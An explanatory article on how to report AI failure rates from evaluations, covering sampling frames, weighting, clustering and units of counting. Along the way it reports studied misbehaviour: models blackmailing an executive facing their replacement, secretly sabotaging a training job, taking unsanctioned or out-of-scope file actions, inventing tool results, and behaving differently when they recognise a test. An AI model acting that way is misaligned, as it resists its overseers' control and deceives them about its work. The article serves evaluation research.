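# Reporting how often an AI system fails in evaluations: sampling, exclusions, missing outcomes, grading and later changes

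## What a measured failure rate claims

To evaluate an AI system, people give it a set of tasks and record what it does. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and government institutes, academic groups and customers also run evaluations. Many evaluations test for failures, such as helping with a request the system should refuse, inventing a source, or deleting a file nobody asked it to delete. Evaluators usually report the result as a proportion, such as "the system failed in 5% of runs". A run is one attempt by the system at one case, and a case is one test situation, which can be a prompt, a conversation or a task.

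Taken literally, that sentence describes past runs of the system, one in twenty of which failed. But most readers want to know how often the system fails when people use it. "It fails about 5% of the time" is a frequency claim, a statement of how often a system fails over a named population of occasions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw the same distinction between a descriptive statement, which summarises observed outcomes, and an inferential claim, which uses the observed proportion to estimate a quantity in a wider population. They compare this to a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, that is a fact about those patients, and a doctor who expects the same for other patients is making an inference.

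To draw a conclusion about an AI system from a 5% failure rate, a reader needs to know the target population, which is all the occasions of use that the claim is about. The reader also needs to know how the tested cases relate to that population, how many cases there were, whether any are missing from the count, and what the evaluator treated as a failure. An evaluator who writes 200 cases designed to make the system fail and one who picks 200 ordinary jobs at random can both report 5%, but the two rates are barely comparable.

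### Four claims that a test might support

Suppose the failure in question is that a coding agent (an AI system that reads, edits and runs code on a user's behalf) changes files it had no permission to touch. Someone might cite a test of the agent in support of any of these:

- The agent can do this (an existence claim).
- Agent A does it more often than agent B (a comparison).
- The agent does it in fewer than 1% of sessions (a bound).
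- The agent does it in about 5% of sessions (a frequency claim).

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) also sorts safety claims by their logical form, and argues that evidence for one form may not support another.

A single confirmed failure proves that a system can fail in that way, however odd the case was and however many attempts it took. Runs without a failure are much weaker evidence that it can't, because the next attempt might produce one. Much red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, is meant to produce this kind of "existence proof", and Chouldechova and colleagues therefore exempt such work from their criticism of attack statistics.

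Comparisons need more care, because both numbers have to measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study of two methods for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, where one method had succeeded on 89% of the requests and the other on 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 attempts at each request, from which a scoring program picked the most promising response, while the other had only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or 98%, so the gap could come largely from the number of attempts. The same problem can arise when comparing two systems. However, a comparison can still be valid when faults in the test make a claim about frequency unreliable. If two agents face the same cases under the same conditions, and the grader (the person, program or language model that classes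 each run) errs equally on both, then a test much harsher than real use can still show which of them does worse on those cases.

The simplest example of a bound comes from a test with no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the bound for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of 520 runs without a failure is $(1-p)^{520}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ reaches 0.57%, so a test with no failures supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the true rate is below 0.57%. Comparing two systems takes far more runs than bounding the rate of one. By Kaur's figures, 299 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a system's true rate is below 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one system fails half as often as another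 whose rate is 1%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 runs of each.

The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Kaur gives the example of a system that fails only on a kind of request that users send all the time but the test almost never contains. The test would find no failures, even though the system would fail constantly in use. Without a further assumption linking the test to use, the test sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

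A claim about how often a system will fail in use depends entirely on how well the test represents that use. The estimate must be neither much too high nor much too low, whereas an upper bound only has to avoid being too low. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure probability by the expected number of queries to get an expected number of failures. At a 5% failure rate, 40,000 sessions would be expected to produce 2,000 failures, but only if 5% is the rate for those sessions. A test that over-represents some kinds of request will not supply that rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that failing on 1% of a rare kind of request and on 1% of a common kind lead to very different amounts of harm.

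### Why a provoked failure gives no frequency

In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published experiments in which a model worked as an email agent at a fictional company. The model read that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, as did a model from Google. The researchers had tried to rule out alternatives by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the chief executive and the board were out of reach. Fortune (2025) quoted their caution that real deployments usually offer more options than the two they had allowed. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

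The experiments prove that those models could blackmail someone, but the 96% rate is no guide to how often they did so in use. If $w$ is the share of real occasions that resemble the scenario and $r$ is the failure rate within it, the scenario adds $w \times r$ to the overall failure rate. With $r$ at 96%, that contribution is 4.8% if one occasion in 20 resembles the scenario, and less than one in a million if one occasion in a million does. The experiment measures $r$ but not $w$, because the researchers wrote the scenario themselves instead of drawing it from a record of use. Another 10,000 runs would make the estimate of $r$ more precise but would not help estimate $w$.

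Searching for failures also affects $r$. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, explored many simulated workplaces, kept the ones that produced striking failures, and then ran each model 20 times in them. In one scenario Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training job in 11 of its 20 runs, while ten other models never did so. Lynch and colleagues offer such rates only as a "rough ballpark". They had adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a low rate for another model may just mean that nobody had found a version in which it fails. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the models. The wide error ranges support this. By the method they use for their error bars, 11 failures in 20 runs are compatible with any rate from about 34% to 74%, and none in 20 with any rate up to about 16%.

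### A fixed benchmark and the wider population

Even when testers don't search for failures, "the failure rate on this test" can mean two things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formally separated them in February 2026 in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those. A failure rate is one minus accuracy, so the same distinction applies to it.

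If a system always behaves the same way on a given case and fails 10 of the 200 cases in a benchmark, its failure rate on those cases is exactly 5%, however often the evaluator repeats the test. But the 200 cases are a selection from the many similar ones that someone could have written, and the system might have failed 6 or 15 of a different 200. Its failure rate across all such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

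Most systems vary from run to run as well, which gives two sources of variation. With $n$ cases and $m$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated population rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the failure rate differs between cases and $\sigma_w^2$ how much the outcome varies between runs of the same case. Extra runs per case reduce only the right-hand term. To reduce the left-hand one, the evaluator has to find more cases.

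The choice between the two quantities can change a conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, describes an analysis of 22 language models in which the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, because they account for the selection of the items. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed benchmark but not across the population of items it represents. An evaluator who writes "model A fails less often than model B" without naming the quantity may therefore be right about the benchmark but unable to support the claim beyond it.

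Generalized accuracy is still not a measure of how often a system succeeds or fails in use, because "items similar to those in the benchmark" may be a population that exists only in the minds of the benchmark's creators. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, reports that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of its file-management tasks. This is good evidence that current agents do so, but it is the highest figure on a constructed set of tasks, and a company that wanted to know how often its own agent modifies unrelated files would have to look at its own sessions.

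### Random error and bias

A measured failure rate can differ from the true rate because of random error or bias. Random error comes from chance variation in which cases the evaluator draws and how the system behaves on them, so it raises the measured rate in some evaluations and lowers it in others. Bias shifts the measured rate in the same direction each time the evaluation is repeated. For example, the cases may be harder than real ones, or the grader may count harmless edits as failures.

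A 95% confidence interval accounts only for random error. If many evaluators repeated the same sampling and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the value that this procedure would give with an unlimited supply of cases. For a rate $p$ over $n$ independent runs, the interval extends roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ to either side. A rate of 5% over 1,200 independent runs gives an interval of 3.8% to 6.2%. With four times as many runs, the same rate gives an interval half as wide, from 4.4% to 5.6%.

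If the procedure is biased, a larger test produces a narrower interval around the wrong value. Lynch and colleagues say that their error bars show how far a rate might move with another 20 runs, and don't account for any mistakes by the language model that classified the transcripts.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example with a large bias. A system schemes in 5% of test runs but 25% of the time in use, because it behaves better when the situation looks like a test. Increasing the number of test runs from 1,200 to 120,000 would narrow the interval to between 4.9% and 5.1%, still far from 25%. Finding the gap requires measuring behaviour under conditions that resemble use. The size of such gaps in practice is mostly unknown. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of a model recognising a test on about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark,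 against under 1% of real conversations, but they note that recognising a test is not the same as behaving differently in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance in the real world.

### An invented evaluation of a coding agent

Suppose a company's programmers use a coding agent, and the company wants to know how often the agent changes files outside the folder that its user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 incident in which an agent erased a firm's production database and its backup during a migration. That incident shows that agents of this kind can fail in this way, but the company needs to know how often it happens.

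The target population is one month's 40,000 sessions. The evaluator can't test them all and has to rebuild a user's working environment before rerunning any of that user's sessions, so taking several sessions from each of a limited number of users saves work. The evaluator draws 240 users, with probability proportional to the number of sessions each had that month, and then picks five sessions at random from each, for a total of 1,200 cases. The agent attempts each case once, starting from the files as they stood when the session began and the request in the user's own words. *Overeager Coding Agents* warns that if the evaluator writes the permitted scope into the prompt, the test no longer measures whether the agent can infer that scope.

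Heavy users were more likely to be drawn, but each of their sessions was then less likely to be chosen, so every session had the same overall chance of selection. A user with 100 sessions has a chance of $240 \times 100 / 40{,}000$, or 60%, of entering the sample, and each of that user's sessions then has a 5% chance of selection. For a user with 20 sessions, the chances are 12% and 25%. Both products are 3%, which is also 1,200 divided by 40,000. This works as long as every user has at least five sessions and nobody has more than 166, which is true at the invented company. The proportion of failures among the 1,200 cases therefore estimates the proportion for the month without weighting. Its margin of error will be somewhat wider than the formula for independent runs gives, because sessions from the same user tend to resemble one another.

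The random draw supplies the link between test and use that a collection of hand-written prompts lacks. It does so for that month at that company, and anyone who applies the result to the following month is assuming that the work and the agent stay much the same. The evaluator can also still spoil the sample after drawing it, by dropping cases or by changing the definition of failure halfway through. For a reader to turn the proportion into a frequency claim, the evaluator's report has to contain five records:

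- the sampling record: the target population, the sampling frame (the actual list from which the evaluator drew the cases) and the method of drawing;
- the exclusions: cases or runs that the evaluator drew and then deliberately left out of the count;
- the missing outcomes: runs that belong in the count but that nobody could class as failure or non-failure;
- the adjudication: the whole procedure that settled the class of each run;
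- the change log: a dated list of what the evaluator altered, why, and which results the evaluator had seen by then.

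## Defining the population and drawing the test cases

The sampling record starts with the target population. The evaluator has to state whose sessions count, over what period and for which tasks, because "sessions with the coding agent" would be too vague. The evaluator also records the agent's version, the tools it can call and the safeguards in force, since a change in any of these can change the failure rate. Safeguards are anything outside the model that limits what it does, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers.

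The period from which test cases are drawn can affect the failure rate as much as the model does. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked many kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, week by week. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. Some of this variation may come from adjustments OpenAI made to the product. A rate reported for "ChatGPT" is therefore hard to interpret without dates.

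The evaluator then names the sampling frame and lists what it leaves out. Williams and colleagues sampled only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, OpenAI's own staff, enterprise accounts, other companies' software that calls the models directly, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. They describe their rates as most representative of this filtered traffic. Such gaps are listed with the frame because they exist before the draw, and the record of exclusions covers cases the evaluator drops afterwards. An evaluator who switches to another frame after seeing results records the switch in the change log.

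The selection rule has to be specific enough for a reader to work out each case's chance of selection. "A random sample of traffic" is too vague, because it could mean a random draw of users, conversations or turns (a turn is one message and the reply to it), and these draws give cases different chances of selection. Williams and colleagues drew turns uniformly, so a conversation with 40 turns was about 20 times as likely to contribute as one with two. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI sampled conversations uniformly and regenerated the final reply in each. Read literally, this rule gives replies in the middle of a conversation no chance of selection, yet OpenAI states the result per 100,000 conversation turns. If failures are more common late in long conversations, the two rules will give different rates for the same model.

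For the company's coding agent, the target is the month's 40,000 sessions, on whatever tasks the programmers brought, with the agent version, tools and permission settings in use that month. The frame is the session log, which, unusually, lists every session in the target. The selection rule is the two-stage draw described earlier, which gives every session a 3% chance of being chosen.

### Weighting an uneven sample

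Cases don't all need the same chance of selection. Evaluators may want a larger share of risky cases than a simple random draw would supply, and they can correct for the imbalance afterwards if they know each case's chance of being selected.

Suppose a chatbot handled 100,000 sessions last month, and the user asked for something risky in 1,000 of them. The chatbot failed in 30% of the risky sessions and 0.2% of the rest. An evaluator who draws 500 risky sessions and 500 others can expect 150 failures in the first group and one in the second, which gives a failure rate of 15.1% in the sample.

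To estimate the rate for the month, the evaluator weights each session by the inverse of its chance of selection. A risky session had a chance of 1 in 2 and therefore stands for two sessions. An ordinary one had a chance of 1 in 198 and stands for 198. The estimated number of failures is $150 \times 2 + 1 \times 198 = 498$ in 100,000 sessions, or 0.50%. The unweighted figure was 30 times too high. In general, if case $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of selection, and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the weighted rate is

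$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}.$$

Weighting removes the bias from uneven selection, but the estimate in this example depends heavily on the one failure found among the ordinary sessions. With no failures there, the estimate would have been 0.30%, and with two it would have been 0.70%. The half-and-half sample is hardly more precise for the overall rate than a plain random sample of 1,000, because about two fifths of all failures happen in ordinary sessions and only 500 of the sampled sessions are ordinary. A sample of about 94 risky sessions and 906 ordinary ones would give the most precise estimate of the overall rate. The half-and-half sample makes sense for an evaluator who mainly wants to know the rate within risky sessions.

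The calculation also depends on the 1% share, which has to come from a count of real traffic. If risky sessions were 2% of the total instead, the rate would be 0.80%. Weighting cannot account for cases that had no chance of selection, because the formula would divide by zero.

### What each kind of frame can support

Evaluators use several kinds of sampling frame, which differ mainly in whether anyone can determine the probability that a real use of the system was selected for the test.

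| Source of cases | Chance of selection | What the failure rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from production traffic | Known | Use by the people and products in the logs, over that period |
| Hard cases picked from traffic | Usually unknown | The picked cases |
| Public conversation sets | Known within the set, unknown for today's users | Use by the people who contributed; a rough guide to other use if someone has checked it against real rates |
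| Prompts written by experts | None | Those prompts |
| Scenarios generated by a model | At best known for the generator's output | Those scenarios, or whatever that generator produces |

An evaluator who draws scenarios at random from a generator can report a valid margin of error for the population of scenarios the generator might write. The mix of scenarios in that population depends on the generator's instructions. As with the blackmail experiments, the evaluator would still not know what share of real use resembles each scenario.

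### Hard cases picked from traffic

A set of hard cases can easily be mistaken for a random sample, because both contain real conversations. With each major model, OpenAI publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests. Its cards include results on a set called Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI built around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. The GPT-5 card described these conversations as "representative of production data". Later cards call them "representative of challenging examples from production data", which is a different population. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also include a warning next to the scores: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

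OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 show how far the failure rate on hard cases can exceed the rate on typical traffic. On the hard set, the model broke OpenAI's harassment policy in 17.8% of cases. For a second test, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would be marked as potentially breaking the same policy. The hard-set rate is about 300 times as high. OpenAI expected users to see such replies even less often than the second test suggests, because it left out the safeguards around the model. The company called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

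Dividing hard-set results by 300 wouldn't give the rates in use either, because the ratio differs between kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues list both rates for GPT-5.4. The model produced disallowed violent content in 16.9% of the hard cases for that category and in 13.7 of every 100,000 real turns, a ratio of about 1,200. For sexual content, the figures were 6.7% and 110.2 per 100,000, a ratio of about 60. Disallowed sexual content was about eight times as common as disallowed violence in use, but less than half as common in the hard cases.

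OpenAI applied a fixed ratio to its test for gender bias in GPT-5.4. It chose more than 600 prompts to be ten times as difficult as normal traffic, then divided the measured bias by ten to get an expected rate. This crude form of weighting works only if the prompts are ten times as hard for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had picked them for the bias they provoked in a different model, GPT-4o-mini.

Hard sets do not even reliably predict whether a kind of failure will become more or less common with the next model. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The hard set gave the right direction in seven. One possible reason is that the set reflects the weaknesses of older models. If a conversation was included because an older model failed on it, partly through bad luck, a new model will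 tend to do better on it without being any safer. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that two earlier models refused less often on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, as expected, because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

Hard sets are still useful for finding and fixing weaknesses. Williams and colleagues found extremist content from GPT-5.4 in about five of every 100,000 turns, so a random sample of 10,000 turns would probably contain none.

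### Replaying past conversations

A developer can't sample a new model's real traffic before release, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use the previous model's traffic to forecast how often the new one will fail. They draw a random user message, keep the conversation up to and including it, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The proportion of failing replies is the forecast. After release, they apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

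The study covers four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 11 categories of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

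OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) expresses each forecast's error as a factor, the larger of the forecast and the observed rate divided by the smaller. For forecasts from recent traffic, the average factor was 1.75 and the median was 1.5. For forecasts from WildChat, a public set of conversations, the average was 2.44. With an error of 1.75, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as 17.5 or 5.7 in 100,000. That may be close enough to decide whether a failure is rare or common, but it would not support a claim that the rate is below 8 in 100,000.

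Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast rate for this behavior was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For replies that encourage emotional dependence on the chatbot, the forecast was too low by a factor of three. Williams and colleagues say that errors as large as the first limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

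For GPT-5.4, replay forecast the rate more accurately than assuming no change from the previous model's observed rate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better overall on the scoring rule that the team had chosen in advance. It did better on larger changes, with the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, GPT-5.2 misstated or invented tool results 65 times per 100,000 turns. GPT-5.4 did so 207 times, and replay had forecast 198. Replay therefore seems most useful for warning of large changes, and somewhat less useful for estimating exact rates.

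The errors could have come from the frame, since people may use a new model differently, or from the replay itself. To separate these, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, so that the conversations came from the right population. Most of the largest errors remained. They estimate that with a perfect replay, no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5. The previous model's traffic was therefore a fairly good frame for the next model, at least within this series. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold after a large jump in capability, because users may then bring the model tasks that the old logs don't contain.

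For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2 when it replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic. This measures the quality of the replay, not the accuracy of a forecast for a new model. The company says it could not check the forecasts in its previous card because it had changed its procedure too much since then. When it replayed both models with the new procedure, it found no significant change in harassment, although the cards give rates of 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because rates from different cards may not be comparable, the record should identify the versions of the replay procedure and the grader, along with the model.

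Even a large replay misses the rarest failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as in the weighting example. That would help only if evaluators can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

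### Public conversations and written prompts

People outside an AI developer can't sample its logs, so some use public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, from people who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of them with five OpenAI models and graded the replies in 19 categories. They found that 95% of the rates were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in production, which is accurate enough to distinguish failures that happen once in 1,000 turns from those that happen once in 100,000.

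In the six categories most connected with agents, such as misrepresenting finished work or lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This may be because about two thirds of the conversations sampled from WildChat had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A company would learn little from them about how often its coding agent edits the wrong files. Sheahan and Carroll could discover these errors only because they had the production rates to compare with. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of other developers' models as well, since the conversations were with ChatGPT.

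Prompts written to test safety are further from ordinary use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 when measured by shared words and 0.19 when measured by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. On measures of the distance between whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, or further. Similar results on the two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use.

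These scores show that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary queries, but they can't be used to correct a failure rate, because two requests can use very different words and be equally likely to make a model fail. Kaur also points out that the comparison covers only ordinary use. Real traffic includes deliberate attacks, and the benchmarks might closely resemble those, as their designers intended. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Without one, an evaluator can use these benchmarks to report how a model handles the listed requests, but not how often it will fail under real attacks.

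### Simulated tools

Even a representative sample of sessions can give the wrong failure rate if the agent runs in conditions that differ from real use. A chatbot may need only the conversation so far to reply, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and contacts servers, all of which may have changed since the original session. An untested agent with access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

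Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools. They drew about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, all from the subset for which they had the full state of the code. The simulating model could see what the tools had returned in the original session and run commands on a copy of the code from that time. It could also search a database of past tool responses and had read-only access to some network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulating model lacked these aids, and in 49.5% when it had them. Guessing would give 50%.

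This shows that the sessions look realistic to that judge, but not that the agent fails equally often in simulated and real sessions. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. If a simulator returns plausible answers where a real server would have refused access, the agent has less reason to look for a workaround, and the measured failure rate may be too low. A better check is to replay a model on its own past sessions and compare the failure rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 and reported that the rates agreed "just about, within error bars".

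The company evaluating its coding agent would face the same problem whenever a session relied on a shared database or an outside server. Its record should state, for each tool, whether the agent used the real one, a copy or a simulation, and what information any simulator had. If the company replayed the agent on its own sessions, the record should compare the failure rates in the original and replayed sessions. It should also count the sessions that the company can't rebuild, because they may be the complicated ones in which the agent is most likely to touch the wrong files.

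### Models that recognise a test

Weighting changes the mix of cases but not how the model behaves within them, so it can't correct for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional evaluations. The usual signs of a test were exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py".

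A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was being tested for alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of conventional alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was again close to that in real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure the team tried. This is good evidence that replay reduces test awareness in chat with GPT-5.2, but the result may not hold for a later model or for an agent working in a rebuilt environment.

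A model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to whether it suspects a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. Such a model might suspect a test without writing so, and counting explicit remarks would then underestimate how often it suspects one.

For the coding agent, using the users' own requests and files removes the most obvious signs of a test, but others remain, such as an old date on the system clock or a server that never responds. The evaluator should use the same detector to measure how often the agent mentions being tested in the test runs and in a sample of the original sessions, and record both rates and the detection method. If the agent mentions a test much more often in the test runs, the measured failure rate may be too low.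 The evaluator can also compare failures between runs with and without such remarks, though the sessions that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways, such as being simpler.

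## Choosing the unit of counting and the margin of error

If the coding agent changes twelve files outside the authorised folder in one session, the evaluator could count one failure or twelve. The evaluator first has to choose a unit, such as the message, conversation, user, case, run or single action, and use it for both the numerator and the denominator. For the coding agent, the unit is the session, which counts as one failure if the agent changes at least one file outside the folder. The agent attempts each sampled session once, so the rates per session, per case and per run are the same, although they differ in many published evaluations.

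### How the rate changes with the unit

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) shows how much the unit of counting matters, although its figures measure signs of mental distress in users rather than failures of the model. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, but only 0.03% of messages do. For possible psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages.

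The ratio between the rate per user and the rate per message depends on how many messages people send. If the average user sends 50 messages a week and the average affected user sends 10 that show signs of attachment, the rate per user will be five times the rate per message. The rate per user also depends on the period measured. More people would show such signs at least once in a month than in a week, unless the same people did so every week.

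Unlike the previous pair, OpenAI's two figures on suicide count different events. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that 0.05% of messages contain "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent", which is a broader category. Nobody can therefore convert one figure into the other, even with a count of messages per user. Both are small percentages of very large totals. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts the 0.15% at over a million people a week, out of more than 800 million.

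A report can also mix two units in one result. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, which Anthropic tested in 2023 on 328 prompts, with five responses to each. The model card, Anthropic's report on those tests, lists four cases in which the model produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640. If one harmful response in five was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts produced between four and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses.

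In *Claude 2*, Anthropic announced that the model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3. A ratio alone doesn't show how often a model fails, because a fall from 40% to 20% and a fall from 2% to 1% both halve the rate.

Counting actions instead of runs can make failures seem more widespread than they were. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in one of its evaluations had taken unsanctioned actions. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, so 8.2% of runs had at least one. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 0.16 actions per run, which could be misread as 16% of runs going wrong. AISI points out that the 19 actions were clustered and not separate incidents.

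Even the 8.2% figure combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If AISI had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs, the overall rate would probably have been higher.

Another common unit is the case, attempted several times and counted if any attempt succeeds. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several developers' published near-zero results and finds that they use different units. A result from OpenAI counts repeated attempts at one task, while one from Anthropic counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, with 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge.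 As with the 392 attempts described earlier, extra attempts alone raise the rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 4.9% in five attempts and 26% in 30.

The coding agent's 5% failure rate per session also differs from the share of users who experience a failure. If sessions were independent, a user with 20 sessions in the month would have a 64% chance of at least one failure, and a user with 100 sessions would almost certainly have one. The evaluator can't estimate the share of affected users by counting how many of the 240 sampled users had a failure, because heavy users were more likely to be sampled and the evaluator tested only five sessions from each user.

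### Outcomes that resemble one another

The usual formula for the margin of error assumes that outcomes are independent, but often they aren't. Five responses to one prompt share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard. Cases written from one template may differ only in a name or a number. Sessions from one user involve the same files and similarly worded requests. If the agent fails in one of a user's sessions, it is more likely to fail in another, so a second session from that user adds less information than a session from someone new.

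Statisticians call such a group of related outcomes a cluster. They measure how alike the outcomes in a cluster are by the intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$, which is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. It is 0 if outcomes in the same cluster are no more alike than outcomes from different clusters, and 1 if they are always identical. With a failure rate of 5% and $\rho = 0.1$, a user who has had one failure has a 14.5% chance of a failure in each of their other sessions.

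The design effect, $D$, is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the measured rate:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of outcomes and $m$ is the average number of outcomes per cluster. The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent outcomes that would give the same precision.

In the invented evaluation, the evaluator gets a clear outcome for 1,080 of the 1,200 cases, and 54 of those (5.0%) are failures. The 1,080 outcomes come from 240 users, so $m$ is 4.5. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 3.5 \times 0.1 = 1.35$, and the 1,080 outcomes carry as much information as 800 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval, which covers random error only, widens from 3.7–6.3% to 3.5–6.5%.

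The correction is small because the evaluator took only a few sessions from each user. It can be much larger when an evaluation reuses its prompts many times. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses gave only as much precision as 407 independent ones.

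*The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and initially treated them as independent. They held only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, so the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Every main effect had the same direction in a clustered analysis, so the main conclusions held.

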